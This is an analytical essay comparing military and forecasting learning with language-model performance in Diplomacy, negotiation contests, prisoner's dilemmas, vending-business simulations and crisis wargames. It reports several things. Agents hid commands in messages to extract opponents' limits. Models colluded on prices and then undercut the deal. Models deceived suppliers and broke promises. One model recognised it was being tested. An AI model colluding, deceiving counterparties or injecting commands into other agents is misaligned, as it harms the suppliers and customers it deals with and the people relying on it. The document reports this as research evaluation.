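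The history of weather forecasting shows how easily people can mistake a lack of tools for a lack of regularity. In 1861 Robert FitzRoy, who headed what became Britain's Met Office, began publishing daily forecasts based on telegraphed reports. After his death in 1865, a scientific committee found that the forecasts had no sound basis, and the office stopped publishing them for more than a decade. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published an attempt to calculate six hours of weather by hand. He predicted an enormous rise in air pressure at a place where the barometer had hardly moved.

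Richardson's equations were largely sound, but small imbalances in his starting measurements ruined his forecast. Balloons, satellites and computers later supplied the observations and computing power he lacked. In a 2015 review, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day of range per decade. The atmosphere was just as regular in FitzRoy's time, but he could not observe most of the cues.

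Statistical formulas are also better than experts at detecting weak cues, and they apply them the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with the results of formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, and the rest showed no difference. So if an environment's validity is measured by how well people predict it, it depends partly on their tools.

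Political forecasting may improve much less than weather forecasting did. Meteorologists know the physics of air and can check their forecasts every day. The atmosphere also doesn't react to what they predict, whereas Egypt disguised its preparations for the 1973 war because it knew Israel was watching. Even weather forecasting has a limit of about two weeks, beyond which tiny measurement errors swamp the prediction. The superforecasters' results show that political events can be predicted somewhat better than they usually are over a few months, but we can't tell from those results where the limit lies.

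### How to find the limit

The most direct test would be to give a large group years of scored forecasting practice, then compare them with untrained people on questions about events one, five and ten years ahead. If people forecast poorly mainly because they lack feedback, the practised group should keep a lead on the distant questions. If the events are unpredictable, everyone's forecasts should do no better than the historical average, however much they practise.

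It would also matter whether a better Brier score came from calibration or discrimination. People can become better calibrated just by admitting how little they know, and this accounts for nearly all the improvement from two minutes of reading in Friedman's study. Better discrimination means they have found real cues. Training and teamwork in the Good Judgment Project improved both, and the superforecasters' lead came largely from discrimination.

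Old forecasts can't easily substitute for such a test. Open Philanthropy reviewed them and found that many were too vague to score. In 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters for the chance of a nuclear war within 50 and 100 years, but the 100-year answers can't be scored until 2097.

Forecasting tournaments also leave out part of what Kahneman and Klein mean by validity, which covers the links between cues and the outcomes of *possible* actions, even ones nobody takes. A tournament can score a prediction that a ceasefire will collapse by March, but it can't score a prediction of what would have happened if one side had made a more generous offer, or if Kennedy had ordered the air strike.

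## How armies learn during and between wars

Armies find out what their actions lead to because an enemy punishes the bad ones, but the lessons come rarely, and soldiers die in the process. Learning can take anywhere from a few weeks for a new radio frequency to many years for a bad war aim. Critics of human strategy infer that humans learn war slowly and with great loss of life, which would leave plenty of room for a faster learner. They are right about the loss of life, but only some of the learning is slow.

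### Training for a war that may not come

The historian Michael Howard, who fought in the Second World War, compared an officer to a surgeon who practices on dummies for decades to prepare for one operation, or a swimmer who trains on dry land for the Olympics (cited in Murray 2009, *Military Adaptation in War*).

Suppose a country enters a major war once every 30 years on average, at random times, and a general holds high command for five years. The chance that a war starts in those five years is

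1 − e^(−5/30) ≈ 15%

so most such generals retire without one, whereas AlphaZero had 44 million games of chess to learn from. Exercises are a poor substitute. Nobody in them is fighting for survival, and an umpire decides who has won, often by the same assumptions that the exercise should be testing. Murray adds that armies need strict discipline to hold together under fire, and that this discourages junior officers from questioning what their seniors believe.

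Murray and his colleague Barry Watts suspected that services that are careless about evidence in peacetime stay careless in war. Their example is Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), which entered the Second World War without having dealt with the problem of finding targets. The RAF relied heavily on bomber crews' own reports until August 1941, nearly two years into the war, when a civil servant named David Butt compared them with photographs taken during the raids. Only one in three of the aircraft whose crews believed they had attacked the target had come within five miles of it.

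### The British army's "learning curve"

In 1914 the British army planned to send six infantry divisions to France. By the summer of 1916 it had more than 50 there, many made up of wartime volunteers. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, it suffered 57,470 casualties, including 19,240 dead. A week of shelling had left much of the German barbed wire uncut and many of the guns behind it intact.

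On 8 August 1918, near Amiens, the British Fourth Army advanced up to eight miles and lost about 9,000 men. Better use of artillery explains much of the improvement on earlier attacks. British teams had set out rows of microphones to time the sound of German guns. Sound travels about 340 metres in a second, so a microphone that picks up a shot half a second before its neighbour is 170 metres closer to the gun. Several such differences give the gun's position. The British used this and other methods to locate 504 of the 530 German guns facing them. They then opened fire without the trial shots that used to give attacks away.

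Historians began to call this improvement a "learning curve", perhaps in the 1980s, in reaction to an older picture of the generals as stupid. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Historiography 1918-Today (Great Britain)* (2021), the memoirs of the wartime prime minister, David Lloyd George, helped establish that picture by portraying the British commander, Douglas Haig, as blind to the reality of the war.

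Philpott, in *Beyond the 'Learning Curve'*, agrees that the British army changed profoundly but finds the phrase "learning curve" too simple, because progress was uneven and the Germans and the French were changing too. In his view, the problem on 1 July 1916 was less that British ideas were wrong than that the troops were unfamiliar with them and lacked the means to carry them out. The French army fighting beside them had enough well-controlled guns and won impressive victories the same day. British learning therefore looks slow partly because factories needed time to produce guns and shells.

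Other historians doubt that the British learned so well. Martin Samuels, whom Simkins quotes, thought the army had adopted an inflexible approach to battle and then found it almost impossible to change it. The Western Front Association's *Tanks and Storm Troopers* points out that the army failed to see how useful its light machine gun, the Lewis gun, could be alongside other weapons in an attack. Joint training of tank crews and infantry was still inadequate in June 1918, 21 months after the first tanks went into battle.

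Comparing two single days also understates the British army's losses in 1918. The army lost about 2,900 men a day on the Somme and about 3,600 a day in its offensives from August to November 1918, though it gained far more ground in the later offensives. In August 1918 it took roughly two weeks to cross the old Somme battlefields, where it had spent four and a half months in 1916. But the German army had worn itself out in its own attacks that spring, and Boff (2012) asks whether falling German morale or British skill explains the result. The British had certainly become better at fighting, but the ground they gained is a poor measure of how much they had improved.

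### Aircraft carriers between the wars

A navy can sometimes learn without an enemy, as the early history of aircraft carriers shows. Britain finished the First World War with HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck. The United States had nothing similar until 1922, when it converted a coal ship into the USS *Langley*.

At the Naval War College in Rhode Island, American officers fought imaginary battles with model ships on a marked floor. These games suggested that carrier aircraft did the most damage when many of them attacked at once. Joseph Reeves, who had taught at the college, took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925 and set out to test the idea on the *Langley*. His crews parked aircraft on the deck instead of taking each one below after it landed, and learned to launch and recover them much faster. Within a few years the ship was operating around 40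 aircraft instead of about a dozen. The navy also held 21 large exercises at sea between 1923 and 1940, which gave officers chances to find out what their carriers could do.

In Britain the newly created RAF took over the navy's airmen in 1918, and the navy did not regain full control of its carrier aircraft until 1939. *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period*, a 1996 collection edited by Murray and Allan Millett, compares the British and American navies. HMS *Illustrious*, which entered service in 1940, initially carried about 35 aircraft, while the USS *Yorktown* of 1937 carried about 80. *Illustrious* carried fewer partly because it gave up space and weight for an armoured deck that would help it survive close to enemy airfields, so the gap was not purely a failure of learning.

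The Americans' games were a crude simulator, and they helped because officers could check the results on real ships. Admiral Chester Nimitz exaggerated when he later wrote that players had fought the war with Japan so often that only the suicide attacks of 1944 and 1945 came as a surprise. The games had not prepared the navy for Japanese skill at night fighting, and the Allies lost four heavy cruisers off Savo Island in one night in August 1942.

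### Weapons and answers in Ukraine

In Ukraine, soldiers have often found a way to counter a new weapon within weeks. Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 about Excalibur, an artillery shell that uses satellite signals to find its target. He said it was about 70% effective when Ukraine first used it and 6% effective six weeks later, because Russian units had adapted their jamming. Jammers can also drown out the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot. Pilots switched frequencies, and the jamming teams followed them. In 2024 Russian units began to control some drones through a long optical fibre, which jammers can't affect, and Ukrainian units copied the idea.

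In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, David Axe describes a Russian tactic and Ukraine's response to it. In October 2025 Russian armoured vehicles began to advance under thick fog, because most Ukrainian drones had ordinary cameras that couldn't see through it. The tactic helped Russian forces break into the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras to a large share of its drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the beginning of December and had fallen to four by the end of the month. Thermal cameras may not explain the whole drop, since attacks also slow as troops tire and losses mount.

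The best series of measurements concerns Shaheds, the long-range drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine's interceptor drones had gained the upper hand over the propeller-driven type by late spring. Russia responded with a jet-powered type that was too fast for most interceptors, and launched about 350 of these in June and 1,500 in July.

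Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, reports that Ukraine shot down 50% to 60% of Russia's jet Shaheds over the summer and 77% of 1,126 in the last full week of November. It shot down 55% of 2,730 in September and, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), 66% in October. Vivdych counts 255 that escaped in the November week in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026).

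The October announcement gives only a total for both types of Shahed, but its percentages imply that about 3,900 were jets. The daily averages are then:

| Period in 2026 | Jets launched per day | Share shot down | Jets not shot down per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 91 | 55% | 41 |
| October | about 127 | 66% | about 43 |
| 22–28 November | 161 | 77% | 36 |

These are Ukrainian government figures, and one week may not be typical. But they show that the defence improved quickly, while about as many jets got past it as before because Russia launched so many more. Many Ukrainians died in the meantime. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) cites a United Nations finding that 95% more civilians died in October 2026 than in October 2025, though ballistic missiles were also a cause.

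### When both sides improve

Armies can look like slow learners because their opponents are learning too. Judging only by the last column, a reader would think Ukraine's defenders had learned almost nothing all autumn. On the Western Front, German commanders responded to heavier shelling by thinning out their front trenches and defending a much deeper zone, so by 1917 the British faced a harder problem than the one they had begun to solve in 1916. Similarly, AlphaZero scores evenly against a copy of itself however much it has improved, and its progress would show only in a match against an older version. The British army of 1918 would presumably have easily beaten the British army of 1914, even at equal numbers.

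This excuses an army's slowness only where an opponent was responding. Nothing the Germans did prevented the RAF from testing before the war whether its crews could find a target at night.

### Who makes an army change

*Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017) reviews the main theories of how military organisations change. Barry Posen argued in 1984 that civilian leaders drive change, working with mavericks inside the service. One of his main cases is Britain's air defence. In 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, pressed for more fighters when the RAF's leaders wanted bombers. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding combined those fighters with radar in the system that won the Battle of Britain in 1940.

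Stephen Rosen replied in 1991 that civilians have limited power over what a service does, and mavericks have even less. In his account, change succeeds when respected senior officers adopt a new theory of how to win and create promotion paths for younger officers who practise it. The development of American carriers fits his account well. Admiral William Moffett ran the navy's aviation bureau from 1921 to 1933, and a 1926 law reserved command of carriers for trained aviators, so ambitious officers could fly without harming their careers. Ernest King, who led the navy in the Second World War, qualified as a pilot in 1927 at the age of 48. This kind of change is slow, because young officers need a couple of decades to become admirals.

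Ukraine's separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, partly fits both Posen's account and Rosen's. In *Time Domain*, Honcharuk (2026) recalls that most of the senior officers he knew opposed the branch, while newcomers from civilian life campaigned for it, which is close to Posen's account. But the branch also gives drone specialists a career of their own, as Rosen would recommend. Honcharuk, a former prime minister, says it has about 2% of Ukraine's troops and inflicts more than 30% of Russian losses. He chairs a drone company, so he has an interest in the argument.

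Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer and historian, asks how armies recover from surprise. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Adapt, Innovate, and Adapt Some More*, his requirements include commanders who let juniors challenge accepted ideas and a way to pass lessons quickly to every unit. Israel's army needed both in October 1973, when Egyptian infantry destroyed many of its tanks with guided missiles. Within days, tank crews learned to look for the launch and fire at the operator, who had to keep steering the missile until it hit.

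Such quick fixes don't always last. Griffin cites Sergio Catignani's research on the British army in Afghanistan, which suggests that when soldiers solve problems well among themselves, the army as an institution may be under less pressure to change. An army can then adapt well in one war and have to relearn the same lessons in the next.

### Mistakes that good tactics can't repair

Millett and Murray studied how seven countries' armed forces performed between 1914 and 1945. They concluded that armies can correct errors in tactics and operations (the conduct of battles and campaigns), but that "political and strategic mistakes live forever". Murray's clearest example is Germany. He thinks no army adapted its tactics better in the two world wars, yet German strategy was so bad it led to national catastrophe twice.

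Tactical errors are easier to correct than strategic ones, partly because they recur. A platoon that attacks badly can try another method days later, while hundreds of other platoons try their own. A government decides only once whether to start a particular war, and that decision changes the conditions for its later ones. In 2022 Russian commanders abandoned their attack on Kyiv after about five weeks and moved troops east. They could not undo the invasion's effect on Finland, which joined NATO a year later and more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia.

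Leaders may also understand a strategic mistake and refuse to correct it. In November 1914 the chief of the German general staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, told the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that Germany could not win the war and should seek a compromise peace. Bethmann Hollweg chose to fight on. Murray believes that leaders often see that a strategy is failing but are unwilling to face the political and personal consequences of changing it. Even if an AI had reached Falkenhayn's conclusion in August, the chancellor would still have had to accept it.

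### What a faster thinker would speed up

Honcharuk breaks adaptation into steps: soldiers observe something new, analysts work out what it means, engineers devise an answer, factories build it, operators train on it, and units use it in battle. He recommends an organisation that makes small fixes overnight, improves the next batch of equipment in about six weeks and redesigns whole systems in about six months. He says the best Ukrainian units already resemble this.

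Faster thinking would shorten only some of these steps. If thinking takes up a share f of the cycle and becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose two weeks of a six-week cycle are spent thinking. Making the thinking 100 times as fast would make the whole cycle only 1.5 times as fast, because the other four weeks remain. If thinking took five of the six weeks, the cycle would become 5.7 times as fast. The advantage of a very fast thinker therefore depends mainly on what share of the cycle is spent thinking, and nobody seems to have measured that share for any army.

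Armies learn more slowly when they are slow to analyse evidence or fail to record and pass on what they have learned. Software could have compared the RAF's photographs with its crews' reports after every raid. Murray quotes a 1967 US Army booklet on Vietnam, which found that a commander leaving a fight rarely told his replacement the full story, so the fresh unit often attacked along the same line and repeated the same mistakes. A system that kept every unit's reports and briefed each newcomer could prevent much of that. Ukraine may have lost time in a similar way. By late October 2026 some air defence units were reporting interception rates of around 80% against jet drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026), but the country as a whole came close to that only a month later. Those units may have had better equipment, in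 which case faster reporting would not have helped the others.

Even after an army finds a countermeasure, production and training delay its use. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) reports that by 1 October Ukraine had prototype interceptors that could hit Russia's jet-powered drones, but manufacturers expected to need up to six months to build enough of them and train pilots. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) estimated that using such defences at scale could cost billions. Fenbert notes that F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of the drones and that Ukraine has trouble getting missiles for the fighters, a shortage that better analysis could not have fixed.

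But a country with good foresight can start the slow steps sooner. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the jets even though Iran, which designed the Shahed, had shown a jet-powered version in 2023. If Ukraine had begun work on faster interceptors in 2025, many could have been ready before the attacks grew in June 2026. But Russia could have chosen other weapons, and a country at war lacks the resources to prepare for everything. Muchitsch names two inexpensive cruise missiles in Russia's growing arsenal, the Banderol and the Filin. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia began using the Filin towards the end of the summer.

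Software also moves some steps from one category to the other. Copying a guidance program takes seconds, compared with weeks to train a new pilot. The interceptor manufacturers are already training AI to help with the chase. Ryan (2025), a retired Australian general, still expects adaptation to remain largely human, because bureaucratic inertia slows every military organisation and better analysis doesn't remove it.

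Waiting for results is the delay that affects strategy most. After its defeat in 1967, Egypt needed six years to prepare a more limited war. President Sadat could not know in 1973 whether that war would lead to the return of the Sinai. The last Israeli troops left the peninsula in April 1982, six months after his assassination.

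## Language models in negotiation and multi-player games

A negotiation game gives its result within hours, whereas President Sadat waited years to learn whether his war would win back the Sinai. Researchers can therefore use such games to test the training claim, that today's methods need a simulator to produce a superhuman strategist. They describe a game to a language model in ordinary prose and let it play immediately, as a person might play a new board game after reading the rules. If the model plays well, its skill must have come from something other than practice at that game.

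### What makes a test clean

A clean test of a language model's strategic skill meets three conditions. The developers have not trained the model on the game being tested. The model plays without a search program, which might choose the moves while the model only supplies the words. The score depends on what a player won, because a judge who grades transcripts can mistake fluent writing for good strategy.

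Even then, a model may have read about the game or the test itself. A model that beats other models may also still be a weak player by human standards. The best chess programs of 1970 beat other programs but lost to human masters.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers of 1901, and whoever holds 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their written orders at the same time, and they can break their promises. A single unit can rarely take a defended province, so players need help from rivals whom they will later have to betray.

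In 2022 Meta anonymously entered a program called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was about twice theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. But Meta had built Cicero for Diplomacy, combining a language model trained on tens of thousands of human games with a separate planning program, so it fails two of the conditions. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication.

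Meta's Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy without messages and learned partly through self-play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects professional players' impressions of it. Diplodocus played Germany, usually an army power, mainly with fleets. It also abandoned areas that people consider vital to push into others that were easier to defend. AlphaZero made similar discoveries in chess, also through self-play. A more recent program, described in *DipLLM* (2025), starts from a language model, but its developers also trained it for the version without messages.

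Duffy and colleagues wrote software that lets any language model play the full game without such training. It describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model that costs little to run. The games stopped in 1925 by the game's calendar. A player who survived until then scored

25 + supply centres held + years left after an outright win

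A player with an equal share of the board would hold 34/7, or about 4.9, centres and score 29.9. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, about the score for surviving with 16 centres without winning outright. Kimi K2 averaged 40.6, Mistral Small 31.1 and Gemma 3 12B 29.4.

The test meets all three conditions, and it shows that general models could use their existing knowledge to dominate weak opponents. It can't show how they would do against people, because no humans played. The play was also far from expert, with the game rejecting between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid, depending on the model.

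The scores also depended heavily on the instructions. With plain instructions, Mistral Small ordered its units to stay put 59% of the time. This fell to 24% when Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to insist on attack. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine of ten games with the aggressive instructions and three of ten without them. A low score may therefore reflect a tendency to hold back by default more than an inability to plan.

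Negotiation seems to have narrowed the gap between good and very good players. o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without messages, but with messages the difference was 0.65, which could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory.

In a separate analysis, four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. The broken promises included failures to act as well as attacks. Promises to support another player's unit were among those most often broken, and weaker models often got support orders wrong, so some promises were probably broken by mistake.

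All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Cicero's games remain the better evidence that an AI can beat experienced people at Diplomacy, but the 2025 games are more useful for judging what a model can do without practice.

### A competition between sets of instructions

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger contest with simpler bargaining in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents then negotiated about 120,000 times over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease, or a job offer.

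Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the contest compared the instructions people wrote, and some of the strategy came from those people. The overall ranking also counted the opposing agent's self-reported satisfaction, so style affected the score.

Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but won fewer points in each. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue against another, warm agents scored higher on average across all their negotiations. Suppose a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations for 50 points each and a cold one closes 60% for 60 points each. The warm agent would average 40 points and the cold one 36. Domineering agents won more points per deal, but the two sides had less total value to share.

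The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal what they would accept. It then pressed them with a question that the negotiation writer Chris Voss recommends. Its opponents' satisfaction was in the bottom 4%. The overall winner reasoned through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before it spoke. It closed 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

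Hidden commands exploit a weakness of language models and would not work on a person, so success against other agents is poor evidence of success against humans. Vaccaro and colleagues had also begun to test the agents on people. When they reported, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations. That is about six per agent, and they estimated that a reliable ranking would require at least 100 per agent.

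### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns more points in a single round, but in a longer game the other player can retaliate.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments that mixed language models with hand-written strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. The players knew the probability that the game would end after each round.

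Against an opponent who cooperates until betrayed and then defects for good, always cooperating earns 3/p on average, and always defecting earns 5 + (1 − p)/p. The table shows these values, calculated without the tournaments' 30-round limit, alongside what two of the models did.

| Chance of ending each round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
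|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Unlike GPT-4o-mini, Gemini changed its behaviour when cooperation stopped being advantageous. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o-mini died out. The tournament exaggerated the difference between them because its rule for adding copies squared any advantage. Gemini averaged 2.21 points a move and GPT-4o-mini averaged 2.17. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

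The models didn't dominate when games were long. In the 10% tournament with the same two models, the most successful player was a short program that guessed which of four simple strategies it was facing. It grew from 2 copies to 7, while GPT-4o-mini reached 3 and Gemini stayed at 2. Models did better in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, where they played against 240 classical strategies and matched or exceeded the best of them.

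These tournaments used no search program and scored the models only on points. But the prisoner's dilemma is one of the most analysed games, and textbooks explain that short games favour defection, so the models may have recalled strategies from their training data. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that random game lengths and unfamiliar opponents made memorised answers of little use. The models' recorded reasoning does include guesses about opponents' strategies, but Gemini could have made its shift at 75% by applying the textbook lesson alone.

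Newer models still differ widely from one another. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. They found that a model cooperated as readily with a stranger whose choices were likely to match its own as with a copy of itself.

### People and models on the same tasks

Two studies from June 2025 compared models with people and reached different conclusions about how flexibly the models adapt.

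*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six language models in experiments previously run on people. In one, the models played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of two simple programs. The first program usually repeated a winning choice and, after a loss, switched to whatever would beat its last choice. The second usually repeated a losing choice and, after a win, switched to whatever its last choice would beat.

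| Opponent | People: wins minus losses | Models: wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| Program that repeats winning choices | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| Program that repeats losing choices | +6.4 | −6.4 |

One habit can explain both of the models' results. After a loss, they tended to switch to whatever their last choice would have beaten. Suppose a model plays rock, loses to paper and switches to scissors. The first program will probably repeat paper and lose, while the second will probably switch to rock and win again. So the models' success against the first program doesn't show that they had worked out how it played. The people adjusted more, but they also fell short of a player who fully understood the second program, who could expect to finish about 30 wins ahead after 50 rounds.

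Zheng and colleagues found similar rigidity in a prisoner's dilemma. With their payoffs, cooperating with someone who retaliates becomes worthwhile when the chance of another round exceeds about 54%. When that chance rose from 50% to 75%, people's cooperation rate rose from 27% to 38%. The models' average rate stayed at about 38%, though Claude 3.5 cooperated almost every time and DeepSeek's R1 almost never did.

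In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much better results for models. They recruited 360 people at two Chinese universities, with an average age of 19, and assigned 120 to each of three tasks. They reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs to make memorised answers less useful.

In one task, players drew from four decks of cards and had to discover which were profitable in the long run. All five models did better than people. In another, players matched cards by colour, shape or number, and the correct rule changed without warning after eight right answers in a row. R1 did about as well as people, and the other four models did better.

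Both studies tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and R1, though not always in the same version, so the tasks probably explain most of the difference in results. The card task had only three possible rules, and the player got immediate feedback when the old one stopped working. The models did worse at rock-paper-scissors, where the opposing programs responded to the results of play and sometimes chose at random. This task is closer to strategy because the player had to find a pattern in an opponent's reactions.

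In the third task, players saw ten red and blue boxes, guessed which colour of box hid a coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their points. People bet cautiously when the boxes were split six to four and raised their bets as the odds improved. R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini bet about 90% whatever the odds and got the highest scores.

Li and colleagues treat this as a failure to adjust to risk, although the largest bet does maximise the average score. With a 60% chance of winning, a 95% stake increases a player's points by 19% on average. But one win and one loss leave the player with less than a tenth of the original points. Over a long series of even-money bets, points typically grow fastest with a stake of

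f = 2p − 1

where p is the chance of winning. That is 20% at six to four and 80% at nine to one, closer to the people's pattern than to the two models'. A learner who can reset the game can afford to bet 90% every time. A government with one army can't.

Models have also played directly against people. In 2025, Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that models did well in games of self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and less well in games that required coordination. Most people in such experiments are ordinary volunteers, so beating them is very different from beating a professional negotiator.

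### A simulated year in business

Business simulations test whether a model can stick to a plan over much longer periods. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine, where they had to order stock, set prices and pay daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs in which it misread delivery dates, forgot orders or went off on a tangent from which it rarely recovered.

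The company Andon Labs later made the test harder by adding dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each model starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages, as of September:

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
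| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

The best models can now keep a simple business going for a year, so losing track of long plans is a much smaller problem than it was in early 2025. They may still be far from good at running one. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's balance, though this is not a score that a person achieved.

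Claude Fable 5.2, which did well on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, came only 12th when Andon Labs tested it in November on running a simulated vending machine business for a year. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report, explains that the model placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, haggled weakly, and knew it was in a test. It recalled details from the paper about the test, including how the simulation sets demand, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. Its score may therefore understate how well it would run a business it believed was real.

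### When the models compete

In another version of the test, several models run vending machines at the same location and can e-mail one another. Andon Labs tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 this way in July 2026. The models wrote to each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, when all three were paying $1.50 a bottle. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

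This is a prisoner's dilemma with three players. If all three charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each earns 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. If every customer goes to the cheapest machine, one that charges $2.14 earns 64 cents a bottle on all the sales, nearly three times as much in total, until the others respond. Sol found a profitable betrayal without looking many moves ahead.

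In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, averaging $10,530 to Opus's $8,094 and Grok's $7,930. This time the models did not fix prices, but Andon Labs found that all three deceived suppliers. Opus invented price histories, Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok concealed duplicate shipments. Since the score is just the final balance, deception lowers it only if the simulated suppliers notice and retaliate. Real suppliers can refuse to deal with a firm that deceives them, warn other firms or sue.

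### Real customers and real money

Real customers have caused problems that simulated ones did not. In late 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic let AI agents run a vending kiosk in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. The agents started with $1,000 and, as Futurism reported, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that journalists manipulated the system into giving away all its stock. Those agents ran on older models, but Fable 5.2 was suspicious of honest customers, which suggests that newer models can trust customers too little.

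In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, whose results appeared in December 2026, Andon Labs let current models start their own businesses. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, web hosting and a way to take payments, but they couldn't contact potential customers who hadn't contacted them first.

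All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. A Santa-themed business made four sales and lost $177, and a same-day service for funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

No people took part for comparison, and many human founders would also have lost money in 77 hours under these rules. The ranking rewards caution more than commercial skill, since a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15.

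## Language models in wargames and simulated crises

A vending-machine test can be scored by the final bank balance, but there is no comparable score for how a government handles a crisis. Professionals study crises with wargames, in which an umpire or a set of rules decides the results. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, describe serious wargames as a way for experts to explore what strategic decisions might lead to. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, writes that professional designers usually care more about how players reach their decisions than about how the game ends.

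Language models can play such games without practice and write out their reasons at every turn. A reader can easily tell whether those reasons sound intelligent, but judging whether the strategy was good is much harder, because the game may have no agreed winner and there is never a real war to compare it with.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who also worked on the prisoner's dilemma tournaments between models, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, an unusually full record and three times as long as the recorded discussions of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis.

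The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear warheads, and the other has a much larger army. On each turn a model assesses the situation and forecasts its opponent's next move. It then announces what it intends to do and chooses its actual move, which can be different. The opponent chooses at the same time.

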